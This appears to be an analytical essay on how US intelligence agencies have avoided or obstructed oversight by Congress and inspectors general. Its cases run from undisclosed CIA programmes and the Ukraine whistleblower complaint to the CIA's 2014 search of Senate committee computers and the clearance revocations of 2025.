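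On 23 June 2009, about four months after Panetta took over the CIA, his staff told him about a counterterrorism programme, dating from 2001, to train small teams to capture or kill al-Qaeda leaders. Panetta cancelled it and informed both intelligence committees the next day. Earlier directors had not told the committees, reportedly on the instructions of Vice President Dick Cheney.

Former officials defended not telling Congress by saying that the programme had never become operational. But agencies must also inform Congress of significant activities they are planning, so this defence works only if eight years of intermittent planning and training were not significant. The statute does not define "significant". If the programme was significant, this was the longest known case in which Congress was not told, and it is the only one of these failures that the agency reported on its own initiative.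 A director who had been at the CIA since 2001 might have found it harder to report.

The House committee opened an inquiry. The disclosure also came during the dispute that led to the 2010 reforms. But those reforms would not have revealed this programme, because they require a president to tell other members about a restricted finding only when he has told the eight.

### The second Trump administration

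American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025. The administration told Republican leaders in advance, but the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees learned of the attack only afterwards. In January 2026, the administration told members of Congress about the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro only when it was under way or over. President Trump said Congress tended to leak, and officials described the raid as an arrest supported by the armed forces.

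The strikes on Iran and the Maduro raid were military operations that the government announced within hours, so the rules on findings did not apply to them, though any covert CIA contribution would still have needed a finding. Informing the leaders of only one party broke a long custom, but no statute requires bipartisan notice before an air strike. The best argument that the administration broke the law rests on the War Powers Resolution, which requires the president to consult Congress beforehand where possible. Officials had time to call Republican leaders before the strikes on Iran, so some consultation was evidently possible. Calling the Maduro raid an arrest might count as relabelling if it avoided a duty that the use of force would have triggered.

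After each operation, the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, stopped sending intelligence reports to lawmakers and their staffs, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026). Banco and Landay report that the pauses were brief and that Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking to the press. Her office also stopped briefing Congress on threats to elections in 2025. Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, has resumed those briefings.

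These interruptions were probably breaches of custom. The duty to keep the committees informed covers the agencies' own activities, such as running informants or mining harbours, whereas an intelligence report usually describes something else, such as how badly an air strike damaged a laboratory. A separate 1992 law made the head of the intelligence agencies responsible for providing such intelligence to Congress "where appropriate". That wording gives the administration considerable latitude to pause reports for a few days, but less to stop election briefings for months. The administration would be in a weaker position if a committee had asked for a particular report, because it would have to rely on the clause on sources and methods. That clause might justify removing an informant's name from a report, but it is harder to see how it could justify withholding everything because of a general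 suspicion of lawmakers.

Congress may also learn less because the agencies write less, and a right to receive reports is of little use when there are none on a subject. The CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views for policymakers and lawmakers. Five current and former officials told Banco and Landay that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. An official in the director's office replied that the number of assessments was close to its historical trend.

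### How often evasion happens

The table groups the cases by the main kind of evasion. The time runs from the start of the activity until the full committees knew about it. For Guatemala, it starts when the CIA learned of the allegation. For the harbour mining, it ends when the full Senate committee knew.

| Case | Kind of evasion | Years until discovery | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme disclosed by Panetta | No notice | Almost 8 | A new director volunteered it |
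| Guatemala | No notice, inadvertent | About 4 | A missing man's wife went to the committees |
| Iran finding | No notice | 0.8 | A Lebanese magazine |
| Warrantless surveillance | Narrowing who is told; incomplete statements | 4.6 | The press, then a confirmation hearing |
| CIA interrogation | Narrowing who is told; late notice | About 4 | The press, then the president |
| Harbour mining | Late notice; incomplete statement | 0.3 | The press and a Senate debate |
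| Iran strikes and Maduro raid | Late notice, if the law required consultation | Hours | The administration announced them |
| Paused reports and election briefings | Probably none, as only custom required them | Almost none | Lawmakers stopped receiving them |

The first six rows are not enough to calculate a rate of evasion, which also depends on how many activities agencies should have reported and what share of evasions has become public. Suppose agencies should have reported 1,000 activities since 1980. If these six were the only evasions, the rate would be 0.6 per cent. If only one evasion in ten has become public, there were 60, and the rate would be 6 per cent. If agencies should have reported only 200 activities, the two rates would be 3 and 30 per cent. The assumptions in these examples are invented, and the public has no way to tell which are closest to the truth.

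The number of notices is secret, and even a declassified total would include only what the agencies reported. The total would also be hard to compare across decades, because the CIA began sending many more notices after 1996. A count of evasions would depend on how one is defined. The surveillance programme could count as one evasion that lasted more than four years, or as a new one each time the president renewed it without telling the full committees.

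The chance of discovery is also hard to estimate. Late notice is much easier to detect than no notice, so the table probably understates how common no notice is relative to late notice. It probably also understates how long evasions last, because it can include only those that have ended. If another programme like the one Panetta cancelled had begun in 2020, it could easily still be secret.

From August 2002 to May 2006, at least three secret programmes were running or in preparation that most members of the intelligence committees had not been told about: the surveillance programme, the interrogation programme and the one Panetta later disclosed. Moynihan had described the difficulty at a confirmation hearing before the mining came to light, saying "we cannot know what we are not told". The committees' own inquiries filled in important details, above all in Guatemala and Nicaragua, but routine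 committee checks did not uncover the problem in any of the six cases.

A committee could in principle estimate the rate itself. Its staff would draw a random sample of an agency's activities, decide which ones the agency should have reported, and look for the matching notices. The Senate committee took a step in this direction after the Iran-Contra affair, when its chairman, David Boren, set up a small staff to audit covert action programmes, but that staff audited programmes the committee already knew about. To estimate the rate, a committee would have to sample from the agency's complete files, because any list the agency prepared for it would leave out the programmes the agency had never mentioned.

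## The right to inspect: inspectors general

Inspectors general are the main officials who search a US government agency's files for what it has not reported. They work inside the agency and report to both its head and Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general whose offices were established by law. Their staff audit whole programmes, inspect particular sites and investigate individual employees or contractors. They can subpoena documents, question witnesses under oath and take complaints from employees. They can recommend changes but cannot order them.

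In the 1970s, Congress found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose own auditors had been too weak to deal with it. Congress responded with the Inspector General Act of 1978, which created 12 inspectors general. A Senate committee wrote that this would remove the conflict of interest of auditors answering to the person whose programmes they audit. The Act removed only part of that conflict, because the president appoints half of today's inspectors general and the heads of the audited bodies appoint the other half.

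Inspectors general must keep Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems, the same phrase the law uses for what the intelligence committees must be told. If an inspector general reports an especially serious problem to the agency's head, the head usually has seven days to pass the report to Congress unaltered.

### Access in law and in practice

The U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General* gives each inspector general "timely access to all records" that the agency holds about its programmes. The Defense Department's inspector general could therefore demand the reports on all nine tests of the drone with the faulty charge.

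Two intelligence inspectors general have their own statutes. Congress created a statutory inspector general for the CIA in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair, and another for the whole intelligence community in 2010, to examine matters that cross agency boundaries. The second has a right of "direct access" to any information the office needs, whatever its classification or compartment.

The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community is entitled to see agencies' records, but according to its *Semiannual Report* (2026), it has no technical access to most of those held outside the office of the Director of National Intelligence. Its staff often have to ask people in the agency concerned for records, and those people may work closely with the subject of the investigation or for him. The office reported substantive delays between October 2025 and March 2026, and wants money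 for secure systems that would give it direct access.

### Denial clauses and their one known use

Some agency heads can stop an inspector general's inquiry altogether. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009), a letter from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, identified seven bodies with such a denial clause:

- the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security and the Treasury
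- the CIA
- the Postal Service
- the Federal Reserve Board

The grounds for stopping an audit vary by agency. The Secretary of Defense may stop one to preserve national security interests. The Treasury Secretary's power also covers undercover operations and policy discussions that could move markets. The Director of National Intelligence has had a similar power since 2010.

Congress must be told each time an agency head blocks an inspector general's inquiry. At Homeland Security, for example, the secretary must give the inspector general written reasons, and the inspector general must then notify Congress and state whether he agrees. The CIA's director must send reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days, and the inspector general may add comments.

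GAO asked the offices of all seven inspectors general how often agency heads had used these clauses, and they knew of one case. In January 1998 the attorney general delayed a report on how the Justice Department had handled allegations linking the CIA, the Contras and crack cocaine, because publication might have harmed a drug investigation. The inspector general told Congress the same day. The attorney general lifted the delay in July, when the investigation was over, and the report came out unchanged. No later use appears to be public. Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, said that in his experience no agency had ever invoked the power (quoted in Office of Sen. Tammy Duckworth, 2026).

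Agency heads may rarely want to stop an inquiry, or they may want to avoid explaining themselves to Congress. An agency that instead responds slowly or disputes what the law covers does not have to send Congress an explanation.

### What "all records" meant, 2010 to 2016

In 2010 the FBI's lawyers began reviewing records before the Justice Department's inspector general could see them, and withheld some that other laws protected, including grand jury testimony, wiretap material and credit reports. The department's leaders generally approved their release eventually, but the inspector general, Michael Horowitz, had to wait for permission from officials he was supposed to oversee.

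At the time, the U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General; information and assistance from Federal agencies* provided for "access to all records" but did not specify what should happen when another statute restricted a record. Horowitz read "all" literally. In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, rejected that reading. It reasoned that Congress had protected these three kinds of record in specific terms, and that a general phrase was not clear enough to override those protections. The office found that the three laws themselves allowed the inspector general to see the material in most circumstances but not all, so somebody in the department still had to sort the records first.

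The department had a reasonable legal argument. Courts often let a specific statute prevail over a general one, and grand jury secrecy protects witnesses and people whom prosecutors never charge. But inspectors general can also keep grand jury material secret, and one who receives only what the department has cleared cannot easily tell what is missing. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on "All Means All"*, Brian spoke for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. She accepted that some inspectors general had abused their powers, but argued that they should not have to negotiate with agency leaders for records within their remit.

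Congress settled the matter in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, six years after the first refusals. The Act kept the word "all", put "timely" in front of "access", and added that the right applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The only exception is for a statute that expressly mentions the inspector general and limits the right of access. Previously, an agency could withhold a record if another law restricted it and Congress had not clearly dealt with the conflict. Now the inspector general gets the record in such cases.

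### Homeland Security, 2025 to 2026

The new wording has not stopped agencies from refusing access. On 2 March 2026 Joseph Cuffari, inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office for several months. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, attached Cuffari's letter to one of his own. It lists 11 denials of access.

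For about ten years, Cuffari's staff could search an immigration enforcement database directly, and they used it for audits and to decide what to audit next. Immigration and Customs Enforcement ended that access in November 2025. The agency that screens air passengers sent extracts from another database, but the inspectors could not check them against the original. The conditions for access to a counterintelligence database would have forced criminal investigators to reveal details of their case to people who might be connected with it. In two other cases, the department refused to read inspectors into compartments even though the agencies that owned the information had approved them.

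The department's general counsel, James Percival, wanted more justification for each request, judged against "six distinct variables", and warned against fishing expeditions. Cuffari answered that he had never asked for unlimited access and that the Act contains no such test. He argued that the department could lawfully refuse him only if a statute expressly limited his access or the secretary formally decided to use the denial clause. Percival had cited no such statute, and Secretary Kristi Noem had not used the clause.

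The department's best case concerns the databases. The Act gives inspectors access to records but doesn't specify that they must have their own login, so the department could argue that an extract is enough. But an extract is a poor substitute when an auditor is checking whether the agency's data are complete. Refusing to read in people whom the owners of the information had already approved is harder to justify in law. If Cuffari's account is right, these refusals were evasion, because the department withheld material without using the clause that might have entitled it to.

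But Percival had reminded Cuffari's office more than once that the clause existed, and had asked for a list of all its open work, including criminal investigations. Duckworth (2026), a Democratic senator, called this an implied threat. She suspected it explained why the office had not quickly investigated the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti by Border Patrol agents. Percival replied that neither he nor Noem had tried to halt anything, and that the secretary needed the list to judge whether she might ever have reason to use the power. Duckworth's suspicion is plausible but rests on timing. Less than a month after she wrote, Cuffari reported the obstruction to the leaders of three congressional committees, although he thought the law requiring him to report such denials had technically lapsed. Later that month Welch and Blumenthal (2026), two more Democratic senators, asked him whether the obstruction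 was affecting any inquiry into advertising contracts approved by Noem, who had by then left office.

### The "urgent concern" route

An inspector general can also learn of secret work from the people doing it. An intelligence employee who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" can take it to the intelligence community's inspector general. The term covers a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, if it concerns national security and is more than a disagreement about policy. Such complaints are rare; in the six months to March 2026, the office received seven and opened 318 complaints of all kinds.

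The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, he sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If it does not, the employee may still approach the committees directly, but must first notify the director through the inspector general, then obtain and follow the director's instructions for contacting the committees securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions.

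### The Ukraine complaint, 2019

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. Michael Atkinson, then the inspector general, found the complaint urgent and apparently credible, and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Congress should have received it by 2 September.

Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern as the law defined it, because a president's diplomacy was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Atkinson disagreed, and on 9 September he told the House intelligence committee that a complaint existed, without describing it. The committee issued a subpoena, the dispute became public, and the administration gave Congress the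 complaint on 25 September, 23 days late. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate later acquitted him.

ODNI's 2026 paper *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* argues that Atkinson based his decision on second-hand information and two biased witnesses. Much of the complaint was second-hand, but at that stage Atkinson only had to judge whether it appeared credible. The White House's record of the telephone call, published in September 2019, confirmed that Trump had asked for the investigation.

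Congress has since rewritten the definition to cover any intelligence activity of the federal government, and the inspector general now has "sole authority" to decide whether a complaint meets it. As with "all records", Congress widened the law after a Justice Department opinion had narrowed it.

### The complaint about Director Gabbard, 2025 to 2026

The next major dispute concerned a different part of the route. An employee alleged that, for political reasons, someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. The Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'* reported that the first allegation was against Gabbard and published parts of the inspector general's letter to Congress. Whistleblower Aid (2026),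 the group representing the employee, published its own chronology, which matches the Examiner's account on most dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025 | The employee files a one-page complaint |
| 21 May | The employee completes it with compartmented evidence |
| 4 June | Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, finds that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but cannot tell whether they are credible |
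| 6 June | The employee asks to contact Congress, and Johnson's office asks Gabbard's for security instructions |
| 9 June | After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds the first allegation not credible and still cannot assess the second |
| 16 October | Christopher Fox takes over as inspector general |
| 4 December | Fox raises the missing instructions with Gabbard |
| 2 February 2026 | Fox makes the complaint available to the Gang of Eight |

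The eight could read the complaint but not keep it or take notes. According to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, the complaint was heavily redacted. When members of the group asked for the underlying intelligence report, Gabbard's office refused to provide an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege, which normally protects a president's discussions with his advisers. Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, called this unprecedented. They also said that, as of 24 February, the employee still had no instructions for contacting the committees.

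Gabbard called the charge of hiding the complaint a "blatant lie". According to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, she said she had first seen it two weeks earlier, that the inspector general had kept it in a safe because the employee had put very sensitive material in it, and that the 21-day timetable applied only to credible complaints. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, agreed that her office had acted lawfully. Whistleblower Aid replied that the original page contained no compartmented information, and that investigators had asked for the sensitive evidence afterwards.

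Gabbard was right about the 21 days, since nobody had found the complaint credible. But the same lack of a finding gave the employee the right to go to the committees directly, and her office was holding up that route. Fox reported that his office's lawyer had asked for the instructions at least once a month, while Gabbard told him that her acting general counsel had never passed the request on. Both accounts could be true. Fox also blamed the complexity of the material, a government shutdown in October and the handover from Johnson, though the last two cannot explain the delay over the summer. Gabbard certainly knew about the request after the meeting on 4 December, and the employee was still waiting almost 12 weeks later.

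The law sets no deadline for the instructions, as her general counsel pointed out, so a director can stall a complaint about herself by doing nothing. He also argued that delivery to the Gang of Eight had satisfied the duty to notify Congress. But the statute lets the employee approach the intelligence committees, and the law allows notice to be limited to the eight only for covert action. Fox's best defence of the restriction was that the agency concerned normally briefed such material only to the eight.

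None of this shows that the allegations are true. Fox agreed with Johnson that the first was not credible, calling it speculation about motives. Neither could assess the second. According to CBS News, Fox said the office had closed the matter administratively in June 2025 and taken no further investigative steps. Fox thought this weakened the claim that the matter was urgent, but it also suggests that the office never established whether the second allegation was true.

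### The dismissals of January 2025

Presidents can dismiss the inspectors general they appoint. After Atkinson sent Congress the Ukraine complaint, Trump removed him in April 2020, saying he no longer had full confidence in him. Trump gave the required 30 days' notice but put Atkinson on leave at once, so Atkinson could not use the time to finish any work. In 2022 Congress restricted the use of such leave for most inspectors general. It also required presidents to give a "substantive rationale" for a dismissal 30 days in advance, and mostly limited temporary replacements to people already working for inspectors general.

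On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including those at the Defense and State Departments. The emails cited changing priorities, and the dismissals took effect immediately. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general. She reasoned that if she did, the president could give notice, wait 30 days and lawfully dismiss them again.

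The notice rule was still law in August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer. It gives Congress a month to object to a dismissal but no power to block it. After the ruling, a president who ignores the rule can expect a court to declare the dismissal unlawful, but may still keep the inspector general out. Presidents who seemed to disregard the independence of inspectors general have typically met bipartisan criticism in Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Oversight of Offices of Inspector General*, but that criticism did not return the dismissed inspectors general to their posts.

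### What the right is worth when its holder can be removed

When a president dismisses an inspector general, the office remains and keeps its right to records. In most departments a deputy takes over automatically, with the same staff, files and subpoena power, so a routine audit of a drone programme would probably continue. A president also cannot take back what Congress has already learned. The Ukraine complaint had been public for six months when Trump dismissed Atkinson.

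Dismissing an inspector general matters most where the law relies on the inspector general's judgment, such as in deciding whether to open a sensitive inquiry, whether a refusal is serious enough to report, or whether a complaint is urgent. Fox, a former aide to Gabbard, wrote that he would probably not have judged the complaint about her an urgent concern. He passed it on because he felt bound by Johnson's decision, according to PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*. Had the employee come forward six months later, the complaint might never have reached Congress through him. Fox may have been right about its merits, but the outcome would still have depended on who held the post.

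An agency head can also influence the office without dismissing anyone. In May 2025 Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, who continued to report to her, in the inspector general's office. Lynch (2025), a Democratic congressman, asked whether this had compromised the office's work on officials' use of the Signal messaging app to discuss military operations, a matter that involved Gabbard herself. Her spokeswoman said Kirk was there as part of a transition team and had found evidence of politicisation among the existing staff.

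The effect of fear of dismissal is harder to measure, because an inquiry that nobody opens leaves no record. Cuffari kept his job in January 2025 and still reported his department to Congress a year later, so insecure tenure does not deter every inspector general. But it probably makes the right to inspect less reliable for matters that involve the president or an agency's head, where an inspector general has the most to lose, than for ordinary waste.

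Congress has protected the Postal Service's inspector general from removal more strongly than those of the CIA and the intelligence community. The Postal Service's inspector general serves a seven-year term and can be dismissed only for cause and with the written agreement of at least seven of the nine postal governors and three members of the regulatory commission. The two intelligence inspectors general have no fixed term, and the president need only notify the intelligence committees before removing them. It is doubtful that courts would now let Congress give them the same protection as the Postal Service's inspector general. In November 2026 a federal appeals court was considering the administration's attempt to remove members of two small government boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). The case followed a Supreme Court decision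 on the president's power to remove the heads of agencies.

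## When the overseen agency controls who is cleared to oversee it

A government can keep an inspector away from a programme without dismissing her, by refusing her a security clearance or access to that particular programme. It can also admit her on terms that leave the agency in charge of the files. The drone inspector's right to see every test report is much weaker if the defence agency chooses which inspectors may use that right, makes them read the reports in its own building and runs the computers they write their notes on.

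### Members of Congress and their staff

Members of Congress need no clearance, because their access comes with election to an office that the Constitution creates (ClearanceJobs, *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances*, 2023). The president, the vice president and federal judges don't need one either, but cabinet secretaries and the CIA director do. If members needed clearances, the president's officials could decide which of them were fit to check the president. But this exemption also means that nobody vets members before they see secrets. Party leaders largely control what each member sees, because they assign the seats on the committees that receive secret material.

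Congressional staff have no such exemption. The executive branch decides whether to clear them, although Congress decides which of its posts need a clearance. Congress also limits how many aides can be cleared. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a representative may have no more than two cleared personal aides, and neither may have access to compartmented intelligence. Senators are also normally limited to two, but those on some committees, such as Armed Services, may have a third, and party leaders can waive the limit.

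A representative may therefore be entitled to read a compartmented report that none of her own staff may read. POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* argues that this weakens oversight, because members depend on staff to sift large amounts of information. Committee staff can provide some of this help, but they answer to the committee's leaders.

Members of Congress don't need a clearance, but that doesn't give them access to every programme. The Secretary of Defense must report to Congress each year on special access programmes, but he may leave out details if he decides that including them would harm national security. He then has to give those details to only eight people: the chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's armed services committee and defence appropriations subcommittee. Most of their colleagues on the same panels aren't told the details.

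### What the Supreme Court decided in Egan

The executive's claim to control clearances rests largely on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine refit facility. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because the job required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* quotes the question before the Court, which was whether the board had authority "by statute" to review the substance of the Navy's decision. The Court held that it did not. The board could check that the job required a clearance and that the Navy had followed its procedures, but it could not decide for itself whether Egan was a risk.

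In a broader passage that government lawyers have quoted ever since, the Court traced the president's control over access to national security information to his constitutional role as commander in chief, and held that this power did not depend on Congress. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, objected that the Court had strayed from the issue in the case, which was what Congress had intended in a statute. Under the opinion, courts should defer "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", an exception that the Federation of American Scientists has stressed. The ACLU of D.C. (2026), a civil liberties group, argued in a court brief that Congress's laws on clearances show that the president's power is not absolute.

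Fisher's reading seems the better one for cleared oversight. Egan wanted his job back, and the Court had no reason to consider an official whose duty was to check the agency that refused her a clearance. But the ruling gives such an official little practical help. Unless Congress passes a law about her position, she would have to persuade a court that her case is different, probably after the inquiry she was working on had ended.

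### Refusals over the surveillance programme

In early 2006 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, began to examine how they had approved President Bush's warrantless surveillance. Its investigators asked for the clearances they needed to see the programme. In May the office told Congress that the government had refused, so the office had closed the inquiry. Alberto Gonzales, by then attorney general, testified in July that Bush himself had decided to refuse the clearances.

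The office's head, Marshall Jarrett, had complained that the government promptly cleared a large team to investigate who had leaked the programme to the press. Officials could evidently clear more people when they wanted an investigation. The ethics office got its clearances in November 2007, after a new attorney general took over, and reopened the inquiry about 18 months after closing it. The office had no statutory right to the information, so the refusal probably does not count as evasion, but it stopped the inquiry as effectively as evasion would have.

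The NSA also left its own inspector general out of the first briefings in October 2001 and did not clear him for the programme until August 2002, according to a history his office later wrote, which Edward Snowden leaked. By then the president had renewed the programme several times without any review by the official responsible for auditing the agency.

The short list also weakened the government's own legal checks. For more than a year John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel with access to the programme, so no colleague there could review his opinions. The lawyers who took over found serious errors of fact and law in them, which led to the confrontation of March 2004. The Justice Department's inspector general later criticised the decision to rely on one lawyer.

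### A reading room run by the CIA

The Senate intelligence committee did get to read the CIA's interrogation files, but on the CIA's premises and computers. In December 2007 the press reported that the agency had destroyed videotapes of early interrogations. Hayden, by then the CIA's director, told the committee that written cables were an adequate substitute and offered to let it read them. Two staff members read them on nights and weekends until early 2009. Dianne Feinstein, who had just become the committee's chairman, later told the Senate in a speech, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (2014), that the cables described far harsher treatment than the CIA had described. On 5 March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study of the interrogation programme.

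The committee wanted the CIA to deliver the files to its own offices, as agencies had in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, proposed a secure site in northern Virginia instead. In return, the committee got unredacted documents, including real names and the locations of secret prisons. It had told the CIA it would subpoena them. The agency agreed to provide them to avoid a long court fight, according to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014).

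Staff read the documents on a network called RDINet, which the CIA owned, ran and monitored. The committee had its own section of a shared drive for its notes and drafts. In letters exchanged in June 2009, the committee asked that only CIA technicians have access to its computer system and that they share nothing from it without permission. Panetta replied that CIA staff would also need access to load and organise documents. The two sides never signed a final agreement. Each time the Senate's staff logged in, they had to accept a warning that they had "no expectation of privacy". The CIA's security staff treated the network like any other agency system, although the committee thought its own part was private.

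The CIA also insisted on screening every document before Senate staff saw it, although the staff already held clearances. It hired contractors, who would not otherwise have had access to such secrets, to read each of the 6.2 million pages several times. The documents arrived without an index, so the staff asked for a search tool. The study took five years and cost $40 million, according to Unredacted's *CIA IG Report Shows Agency Spied on Senate Staff After All* (2014).

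In May 2010 the staff noticed that some documents had disappeared. CIA personnel first denied removing them, then blamed the technicians, then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. Feinstein eventually learned that the CIA had removed about 870 documents or pages in February and another 50 in May. The CIA's board instead described a single removal of 926 documents in May, and said the agency had released them by mistake before checking whether the president might claim executive privilege. The White House reviewed the documents, and the CIA returned most but not all of them.

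A mistaken release is a plausible explanation, and an agency may have good reasons to ask for documents back. But the committee found out about the removals only because its staff happened to look for files they had already seen. The CIA apologised, and the White House agreed there should be no more removals without notice. According to the committee's published study, the White House also withheld about 9,400 other documents while it considered whether to claim privilege.

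### The search of the committee's computers

In 2010 the staff's searches turned up drafts of what became known as the Panetta review, in which CIA employees had summarised the documents going to the committee. Feinstein said these drafts acknowledged significant wrongdoing by the agency. The CIA considered them privileged and outside the agreed scope of the study. The committee believes most of them also disappeared from its side of the network later that year, though the staff had kept copies.

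The committee approved its 6,300-page study in December 2012. When the CIA disputed important parts of it in June 2013, the staff saw that the agency's response contradicted its own internal review. They took a printed portion of the review to a safe in the Senate. Under the 2009 letters, CIA reviewers were supposed to check any document before it left the site, but the staff did the redactions themselves. Feinstein said this kept to the spirit of the agreement, and argued that the staff had to protect the document because the CIA had already removed files and destroyed videotapes. That fear was reasonable, though the CIA's suspicion of a breach is also understandable.

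Two CIA lawyers had three technicians look through the committee's drive between 9 and 12 January 2014, although the agency could have asked the committee how it had obtained the review. The lawyers also told a CIA computer-monitoring team that the director, John Brennan, had ordered a further check of the committee staff's activity. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) found no evidence that Brennan had ordered or known of this further check.

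Brennan stopped the investigation on 14 January, told Feinstein about it the next day and proposed a joint review, which the committee declined. The CIA's Office of Security then continued investigating on its own. It searched all the emails of the committee's majority staff on the network for keywords, and read some of them. The inspector general's one-page *Summary of Report* (2014) says that the Office of Security had not known of Brennan's order to stop.

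On 7 February the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, suggesting that they had exploited a software flaw to get access to the Panetta review. He had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation programme, and Feinstein told the Senate that the study mentioned him more than 1,600 times. She saw his report as potential intimidation. According to the inspector general's less sinister account, the acting general counsel had previously recused himself from the subject and relied on inaccurate information from colleagues.

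The inspector general concluded in July 2014 that the accusation against the Senate staff had no factual basis, though he examined only the conduct of CIA personnel and did not fully investigate the staff. He also found that all five CIA employees had acted improperly and that the three technicians had not been candid with his investigators. The search tool did have a flaw. According to emptywheel's *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search* (2015), it ignored access restrictions from 2009 to April 2013, and a Senate staff member told the CIA in November 2012 that it was exposing the committee's own work.

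Brennan apologised to Feinstein, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone. One reason, a Senate aide told PBS, was that the committee's computers were on a network the CIA was allowed to monitor. Brennan then appointed an accountability board, chaired by the former senator Evan Bayh. The Verge reported that the board found the five CIA employees had acted reasonably in response to a possible security breach.

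The board's best argument was that nobody had written rules for a suspected breach, and that CIA staff had often checked the Senate side of the network for particular documents, sometimes at the committee's request. That could excuse a search for the Panetta review, but it is a weaker excuse for reading the committee staff's emails, since the CIA had told a court that the committee's work on the system was "the property of the Committee" (quoted in Wyden 2014, *Wyden Statement on CIA Search of Computers Used by Senate Intelligence Committee*).

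### The fight over publication

In April 2014 the committee voted 11 to 3 to seek publication of the study's roughly 500-page summary. President Obama's administration gave the CIA, which the study criticised, the leading role in deciding what to remove. Feinstein postponed publication in August because she thought the CIA's proposed deletions hid evidence for the study's main findings.

Much of the argument was about pseudonyms. The committee wanted to give CIA officers false names so that readers could follow each person through the text, but the CIA feared that other details would identify the officers. The committee largely gave way. It published the summary on 9 December, a few weeks before the Republicans took control of the Senate, but the full study is still secret.

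The committee eventually succeeded, although the CIA controlled the building, the network and much of the redaction. It had unusual advantages, including a near-unanimous vote at the start, a chairman willing to confront an administration of her own party, and several years to work. The same delays might have stopped an inquiry with a smaller majority or a six-month deadline.

### The revocations of 2025

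The executive can revoke the clearances of an overseer's staff. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of people including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Zaid, a lawyer, had represented the employee who filed the Ukraine complaint. Whistleblowers in secret programmes need lawyers with clearances, so revoking a lawyer's clearance can affect what reaches Congress.

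Zaid sued, and in December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) blocked the order as it applied to him. Several earlier rulings had also rejected the use of summary revocations to punish lawyers for the clients they represent. The government appealed. In May 2026 its lawyer argued that courts could never review a revocation, even if the president had acted because someone refused to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, 2026). The judges questioned whether Trump's related orders against four law firms were a defensible use of his authority (Bloomberg Government, *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*, 2026).

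On 19 August 2025 Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. She accused them of offences such as politicising intelligence and failing to protect secrets. At least two were working for Congress, according to a letter from House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025), who received her memo only after it became public. One was Maher Bitar, national security adviser to Senator Adam Schiff, who had led the first impeachment of Trump. Bitar had also worked for Schiff on the House intelligence committee.

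An aide to Gabbard said that people who "politicize and weaponize intelligence" should not have clearances. An unnamed American official quoted by The Spokesman-Review worried that revoking a Senate aide's clearance came close to breaching the separation of powers. Gabbard may have had evidence against some of the 37, but she did not publish it. Harry Hannah, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years, wrote in *Purged by Tweet* (2026) that he had received no warning, interview or specific allegation.

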